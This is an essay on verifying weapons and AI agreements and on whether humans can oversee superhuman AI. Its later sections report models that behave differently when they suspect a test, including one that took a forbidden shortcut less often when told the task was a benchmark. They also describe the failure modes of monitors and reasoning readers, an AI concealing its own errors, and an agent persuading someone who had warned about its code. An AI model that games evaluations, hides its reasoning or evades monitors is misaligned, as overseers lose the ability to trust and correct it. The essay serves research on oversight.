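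After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept economic sanctions in place until it complied. Inspectors could now go to undeclared sites. By 1998 they had uncovered and dismantled most of the nuclear programme. In March 2003 the IAEA's head reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States invaded anyway and found no active nuclear programme, so the inspectors had been right.

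In response to the failure in Iraq, the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that adopts it must give information about its whole nuclear industry, including mines and research. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples elsewhere to look for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are hard to clean up. But the protocol is voluntary, and at the end of 2024, 45 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements didn't have one in force.

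### North Korea's false declaration

In its first declaration to inspectors, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and the two didn't match. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when it was last purified. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation, and therefore to plutonium that North Korea hadn't declared.

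American satellite images then revealed two undeclared buildings of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account, and refused to let inspectors in, saying they were military sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, and its board backed the demand in February 1993. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

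A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear bomb. It let inspectors back in 2007 but expelled them again in 2009. Outsiders now have to monitor the program with satellite images, air samples and earthquake sensors, according to Georgia Tech.

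Safeguards inspectors used tiny samples to detect North Korea's lie within months. Their work also gave diplomats time to negotiate a freeze, but no one who could have stopped North Korea permanently was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

### Iran at the end of 2026

A 2015 agreement capped Iran's enriched uranium and gave inspectors unusually wide access. The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then far exceeded the limits.

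On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, because it hadn't cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

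Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. That could be enough for ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Under its guidelines, the IAEA should check such material every month, but it has been unable to verify Iran's stock for about a year and a half. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day.

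The IAEA's board voted 23 to three on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Russia and China voted against it and can veto sanctions, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

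Iran's ambassador argued before the vote that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. The war did interrupt verification, but Iran's refusal to allow access has prolonged the interruption, and the absence of any reported diversion means little while inspectors cannot check.

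### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. Members declare their stockpiles and destroy them while international inspectors watch. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. No other inspection system has overseen the removal of so many weapons.

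But inspectors can watch a government destroy only the weapons it reveals. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some weapons. International investigators blamed its forces for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018, which killed 43 people. The convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors learned of more than 100 sites that might have been part of the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

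Destroying those 1,300 tonnes still mattered because the Syrian army could otherwise have used them in the war. Members also had a stronger tool than the one they chose, since the convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union co-sponsored it but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the size of the programme only from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

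Inspectors might not have found the Soviet programme either. A vaccine factory and an anthrax factory use much of the same equipment, and a scientist can destroy a culture before a visit and regrow it from a single vial. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets. Still, a team with the right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have examined the victims and the laboratory while the evidence was fresh.

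### Detecting a breach and stopping it

| Programme | Who found the breach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Inspectors, but only after Iraq lost the 1991 war | Inspectors dismantled most of the programme |
| North Korea, nuclear | Inspectors, helped by satellite images | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
| Iran, nuclear | An exile group in 2002, then inspectors | Sanctions, a deal and two rounds of bombing; the uranium is still unverified |
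| Syria, chemical | Investigators, after attacks on civilians | Syria lost its vote but kept undeclared weapons |
| Soviet Union, biological | Defectors | Russia's admission in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed |

Inspectors found it much easier to dismantle a programme when the government had lost a war or had already decided to give it up. South Africa built nuclear devices in the 1980s, secretly dismantled all seven by 1991 and told the world in 1993 (SIPRI, 2023). Inspectors then had to confirm that nothing was left.

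The table also leaves out governments that never started weapons programs because they expected to get caught. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, cost and public opinion must explain some of the difference, so nobody can say how much of it is due to inspections.

### What an AI inspectorate could count

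In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Nuclear inspection works mainly because bombs need a rare material that inspectors can weigh. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip.

| | Could inspectors count it? | How a country could get round the count |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, since a few companies make nearly all of them | Smuggle chips, or show inspectors fakes |
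| Data centres | The largest, from their buildings and power use | Spread chips across ordinary-looking buildings |
| Large training runs | Only with access to the chips or their records | Split a run between sites, or disguise it as customer use |
| Copied model weights | No | Copy the file |
| Algorithmic progress | No | Train an equally capable model with fewer chips |

An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who steals it can make as many copies as they like, which they couldn't do with stolen plutonium. Thieves need chips to run the model, so a limit on chips would restrict how many copies they could use at once. But they would need far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

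Better algorithms would steadily weaken any fixed limit. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a country that needed 10,000 chips to train a dangerous model would need only 1,250 two years later. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and a hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous each year.

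### How well the United States tracks chips

The best evidence on chip tracking comes from American export controls, which restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against the head of a Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed, a cloud-computing firm in Singapore (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). They allege that he and others conspired to divert about $2.5 billion in servers to China.

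If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, that would be about 67,000 chips. Working together, that many Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about six weeks. Under California's law, that is the amount of training at which a model starts to count as a frontier model. An inspector who counted the chips once a year could therefore miss an entire training run.

Prosecutors also say that the group kept "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to show American inspectors after the real ones had left for China (ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026)). No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, the inspectors made a mistake that the IAEA avoids by measuring the uranium in containers instead of just counting them. Running a timed calculation on each server would have exposed the replicas immediately.

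Enforcement has also been slow. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That was about 18 months before the December charges. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that universities on an American blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips.

One proposal would check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, takes at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Singapore unless someone extracts its secret key and puts it in a fake chip.

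Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, because chips, unlike enriched uranium, can be used remotely. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To enforce it, officials will have to find out who the data centres' real customers are, and a Chinese company could conceal its identity by renting through a firm registered elsewhere.

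Imperfect controls can still slow a developer. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres. That figure comes from unnamed sources, and the company may have reason to exaggerate the harm.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty might be, because the buyers never agreed to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers what governments could check under an agreement. It recommends tracking chips, because inspectors would struggle to find a secret data centre. Tracking would probably have to start at the factory, since a government could omit chips it already owned from its declaration, as North Korea did with plutonium.

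Inspectors would then have to learn what the declared chips were doing. One mechanism in the paper limits the networking equipment that connects them. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. A cap on the connections between groups would therefore obstruct training but leave most commercial use unaffected. Developers could weaken the cap's effect by using distributed training methods that need less communication. The paper also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat.

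Mauricio Baker and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A country would have to defeat several layers at once. Three layers that each had a 40% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 78% of the time, if their failures were unrelated. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these devices.

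Whistleblowers may matter most where inspectors have nothing physical to count. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, would restrict research into more efficient algorithms as well as large training runs. To enforce the limits on research, a government would have to rely on researchers to report forbidden work. Pasechnik's defection shows that insiders can expose violations, but he defected 14 years after the biological weapons treaty took effect.

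### The case for an IAEA for AI

An AI inspectorate could help rivals who would both prefer to slow down but don't trust each other. If the United States and China each fear that the other will secretly race ahead, a reliable count of chips gives both a reason to wait. The inspectors would need to notice a large violation early enough for the other side to respond, but they wouldn't have to catch every small one.

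The AI industry is also concentrated enough for inspections to begin. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 sites with a few hundred inspectors, so the number of large data centres wouldn't by itself make inspection impossible.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for AI oversight, partly because it mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency that did not inspect the leading AI countries would miss the companies most likely to build dangerous systems, most of which are in the United States and China. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But missiles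 have no commercial use, whereas the chips used to train AI models can also run a hospital's software.

Governments and companies would also worry about what inspectors learned. A data centre may hold trade secrets, customers' private data and military work. An enemy could also use the list of sites to choose targets. Iran has told the IAEA that information about its nuclear programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". Monitoring devices that report only whether a run exceeds a limit would reduce the risk of exposing what a data centre holds, but not the risk from a leaked list of sites.

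A smaller agency might be easier to create. *Signals in the Noise* proposes one that would monitor but not regulate. It might have warned the Australian government sooner about the Medicare breach, but it wouldn't stop a government that had decided to cheat.

Enforcement is the part of weapons inspection that would be hardest to copy for AI. The IAEA's board took 15 months to send its finding on Iran to the Security Council, and AI companies replace their leading models faster than that. The United States and China could each veto any Security Council penalty against themselves. Countries could avoid the Council by agreeing on the response in advance in a treaty, such as requiring chip suppliers to halt sales to a country that turned inspectors away. That would give inspectors some leverage over a country that needed to import chips, but very little over one that could make its own.

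## Whether people can oversee AI more capable than themselves

Someone overseeing superintelligent AI might not recognise a dangerous plan even after reading all of it, unlike a weapons inspector, who knows what a bomb factory looks like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that methods of confining such a system would work only temporarily at best.

### The argument from superior capability

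The argument that oversight would fail has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer can prevent harm only by recognising a bad action in time and having the power to stop it.
2. A system that surpasses its overseer at every task can choose actions that the overseer doesn't recognise as bad, act before the overseer can respond, and get round attempts to stop it.
3. People therefore can't prevent such a system from doing harm if it acts against their interests.

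The conclusion does not settle whether superintelligent AI would act against people's interests. A system whose goals reliably matched its users' goals would need little oversight, but people would need some oversight to find out whether they had built such a system.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because people can also set limits in advance. A company that never gives an agent access to its live database doesn't have to recognise a dangerous command to that database. Such limits become harder to choose as systems become more capable, because choosing them requires foreseeing what a system might do.

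People can sometimes recognise a bad action without having the skill to perform a good one. A patient can tell that a knee still hurts after an operation without knowing how to operate. Judging a decision before its results arrive is much harder. A beginner at chess can confirm that a king is in checkmate but can't tell whether a quiet move 20 turns earlier was brilliant or a blunder. Advice from superintelligent AI on pension reform would be similarly hard to judge, because the results would take decades to appear.

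People do have the advantage of knowing what they want, but they can object only to consequences they foresee or hear about from someone else.

An AI that is better than its overseer at every task is also better at finding its own errors. An honest system could report them, but one whose aims conflicted with its overseer's would have a reason not to, even though that is when the overseer would most need its help.

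Whether people can intervene in time depends more on how the system is designed than on how intelligent it is. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait if its actions take effect only after approval. But when the system could do a year's work during the wait, a company with impatient customers might let it act unless someone objects, or approve every action without reviewing it.

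Intelligence alone also doesn't give a system control of a bank account or a power station, because people decide what to connect it to. But in 2026, agents far short of superintelligence broke into real computer systems during tests. People can also give up the power to stop a system without noticing, even if its off switch still works. If a hospital used one AI for diagnosis, staffing and ordering drugs, it might have to close wards to switch the AI off.

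The argument is therefore most convincing about recognising bad actions. Whether people have the time and power to intervene depends partly on what they build, buy and connect, although a capable enough system could exploit their mistakes.

### Checking can be easier than producing

Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes a few seconds. If much of a superintelligent AI's output were similarly easier to check than to produce, a less capable overseer could still catch its errors.

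The best example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checking program accepted the whole proof in less than half an hour.

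The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

- The library's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library. Two independent tools had compared them.
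- Every step is valid. Several checking programs agreed, and two of those come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

People needed mathematical judgment mainly to vet the statement, which takes only a few lines but relies on definitions elsewhere in the library. Nobody had to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. Sutherland and another mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, used Claude to run their checks, which is less of a concern because the verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone can run again.

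Mathematicians knew that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was correct before they could explain it. Two days after the release, the human-readable guide was still a 265-page draft that reduced the hypothesis to 13 others without fully proving any of them (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). This is encouraging for oversight because it shows that people can be confident in work they don't yet understand.

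But this kind of check requires an exact statement of the goal, and most decisions don't have one. To check a decision on a disability claim this way, somebody would have to define disability, sufficient evidence and fair treatment precisely enough for a computer to apply the definitions to any claimant.

An exact instruction can also be wrong. Robodebt's averaging rule was precise but unlawful, and a more capable AI would only have applied it more efficiently.

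Even a correct statement covers only what it mentions. A proof that a program sorts a list of patients correctly doesn't show that the program keeps the list private. The statement could include a condition about privacy, but nobody could list everything that mustn't happen in an open-ended task such as running a hospital.

Formal checks are therefore more promising for setting limits than for judging whether a system has done its whole job well. Before running an AI-written program, a company could require a proof that the program never changes customer records. The check would work the same way whether a superintelligent AI or a trainee wrote the program. The proof would still depend on an accurate description of the computer and everything connected to it.

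Experiments can check some work that can't be specified exactly. Researchers could test an AI-designed drug even if they didn't understand how it works, as they already do with some drugs. But trials are slow and miss rare harms, and governments can't run a trial of a decision they can make only once.

### AI that helps people judge

If people can't judge an AI's work alone, other AI systems might help them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides who is right. Suppose an AI recommends a 400-page tax reform. The opposing AI can point to a false figure on page 310, which the judge can check without reading the whole document. The method works only if defending a falsehood is harder than exposing it.

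Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate between AI models helps people judge answers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while two AI models that had read it argued for different answers and quoted passages. People who saw the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. However, they could have understood the story if they had read it, whereas a person judging superintelligent AI might not understand the material even with full access to it.

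Researchers have also considered a chain of overseers, in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on. A chain is useful only if each step is very reliable. If each of seven steps worked 90% of the time and their failures were unrelated, the chain would work only about 48% of the time.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how well such chains would work, using four games between stronger and weaker AI models. It measured ability on the scale used for chess ratings and considered a rating gap of 400, at which the better chess player typically takes about 91% of the points. At that gap, overseers would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% in the other three, one of which involved finding a flaw hidden in computer code. Success rates fell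 further at wider gaps. The games were simplified, and better methods could raise these rates, but the results give little reason to expect that a chain would work by default.

Results from 2026 on more ordinary work are better. Anthropic's AI reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But a programmer with enough time could have understood most of those commands, so the experiment mainly shows that AI can make up for human haste and fatigue. Nobody has shown that it can do so when a person cannot understand the work at all.

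AI helpers can share the blind spots of the models they check. They can also persuade a judge of something false, as the agent in AISI's July test nearly did with the student who warned about its code. Persuasion doesn't matter much if a debate depends on a figure that the judge can look up, but the judge can only choose the more convincing speaker if the debate depends on an idea that no person can grasp.

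These methods are also hard to test where they would matter most. Khan and colleagues could score their judges because they knew the right answers. If a system surpassed every expert, nobody would know the right answers to the hardest questions.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

A person who can't follow an AI's plan may still be able to tell that the AI intends to deceive them. Today's models often write their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so an overseer can check that reasoning for bad intentions without judging the action itself.

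The UK's AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities about how long people will be able to oversee AI. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) concludes that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them, and identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could deteriorate. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing methods largely work well on today's systems.

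| What overseers can inspect | Its value in 2026 | How it could become less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The most informative source | New kinds of model may reason in internal states that people can't read |
| Actions | Reveals obviously harmful behaviour | Harm may be hard to recognise from the actions alone |
| Internal activity | Simple detectors are entering use, while more advanced methods remain experimental | Future models may use concepts that people don't have |
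| Memories and messages between agents | Mostly ordinary text | Future systems may use formats that people can't read |

The experts disagreed about several of these points, including whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning. They also disagreed about whether monitoring a system's actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. If that is enough, losing access to a model's reasoning would be less serious.

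Developers can make a model's reasoning less informative as evidence if they penalise what the model writes in it. Google found this after doing so by accident, and reported it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October 2026.

Inspecting a model's internal activity could help if its written reasoning became unreliable. The simplest detectors, called linear probes, look for patterns in that activity that match something a person has defined, such as deception. To build one, people need examples of what it should detect. Taylor and colleagues consider this approach promising as a backstop but not yet ready to replace other methods.

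Their ratings of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research, so they don't address superintelligent systems. The evidence since May has been mostly discouraging. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

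### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the December findings. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

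Both models were right to suspect a test, and suspecting one isn't misbehaviour. The 96% figure would be much less worrying if the model also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work and behaved the same way in both settings. An overseer needs to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold. An earlier version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

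OpenAI found a different pattern in six models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and found that they did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A model can therefore look more dangerous than it is if it misunderstands a test, or safer than it is if it understands the test.

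Anthropic's investigators used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to judge whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. They found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) mainly criticizes the company for not reporting whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the model's good results in other tests.

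More capable systems will probably be better at telling tests from real work, so developers will have to rely more on monitoring them during real work. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. Those conditions fit today's models better than a superintelligent one, which might need little reasoning to do things that people find hard.

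### Waiting to build such systems

Another reply is that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI until they can oversee it. They could use the extra time to improve the methods above on models whose mistakes they can still recognise. The proposals in Congress and California to limit the pace of development could provide some of that time. Like release approval, though, they would mean losing some of AI's benefits and wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

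Somebody would have to decide when to end the wait. They could require a developer to show that its overseers, with AI assistance, can find harmful actions that testers have planted in work the overseers couldn't have produced themselves. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the oversight was adequate, because a superintelligent system might do something that the people or models who designed the planted actions hadn't thought of.

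People may soon have to oversee AI more capable than themselves. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to Nextgov/FCW's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), another group, Sentinel, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

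Before the November update, even the AI Futures author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that such AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Forecasts that change this quickly could change again, in either direction. But governments can act without an exact date. If there is even a one-in-three chance of superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, oversight methods that need five more years of research could easily come too late.

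### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people think humanity should eventually let superintelligent AI make certain decisions. Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that this view was common inside Anthropic (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 25 November 2026). Supporters argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer.

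Mills cited past remarks by Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if another arrangement would be more efficient. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Amodei has mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks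 it may be necessary to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction he drew, since a life-critical medical decision can be a task. A 2024 essay fits it less well. In that essay, he suggested that AI systems in a future economy might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward, which sounds closer to governing.

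Other executives had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people shouldn't be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Castro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November.

Their stated positions are close to Amodei's. He nevertheless accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Amodei's complaint has some merit because all these companies sell AI that takes over more and more work, but it also applies to Anthropic.

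The comparison with self-driving cars supports letting AI make some decisions, but not handing society over to it. A regulator can measure deaths per million miles without understanding any of the car's decisions, and can take the cars off the road if the figure rises. This is useful oversight, even though nobody approves each turn. People can't measure the results of a decision to start a war in the same way, or reverse it afterwards.

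It may also be hard to delegate tasks to AI without letting it govern. A finance ministry could let AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then audit the spending. Each step might be sensible, and the minister would still sign the budget. But if no one in the ministry could explain the forecast or find a mistake in the draft, the signature would be a formality. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will lose control in roughly this way, by no longer understanding the systems that run finance and politics.

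A ministry could guard against this by keeping economists who make their own forecasts and by refusing any budget those economists can't explain. It would then have to accept a worse budget whenever they couldn't explain the AI's better one. Amodei's principle that self-determination comes before efficiency implies accepting the worse budget, as do Altman's and Wang's calls for human control.
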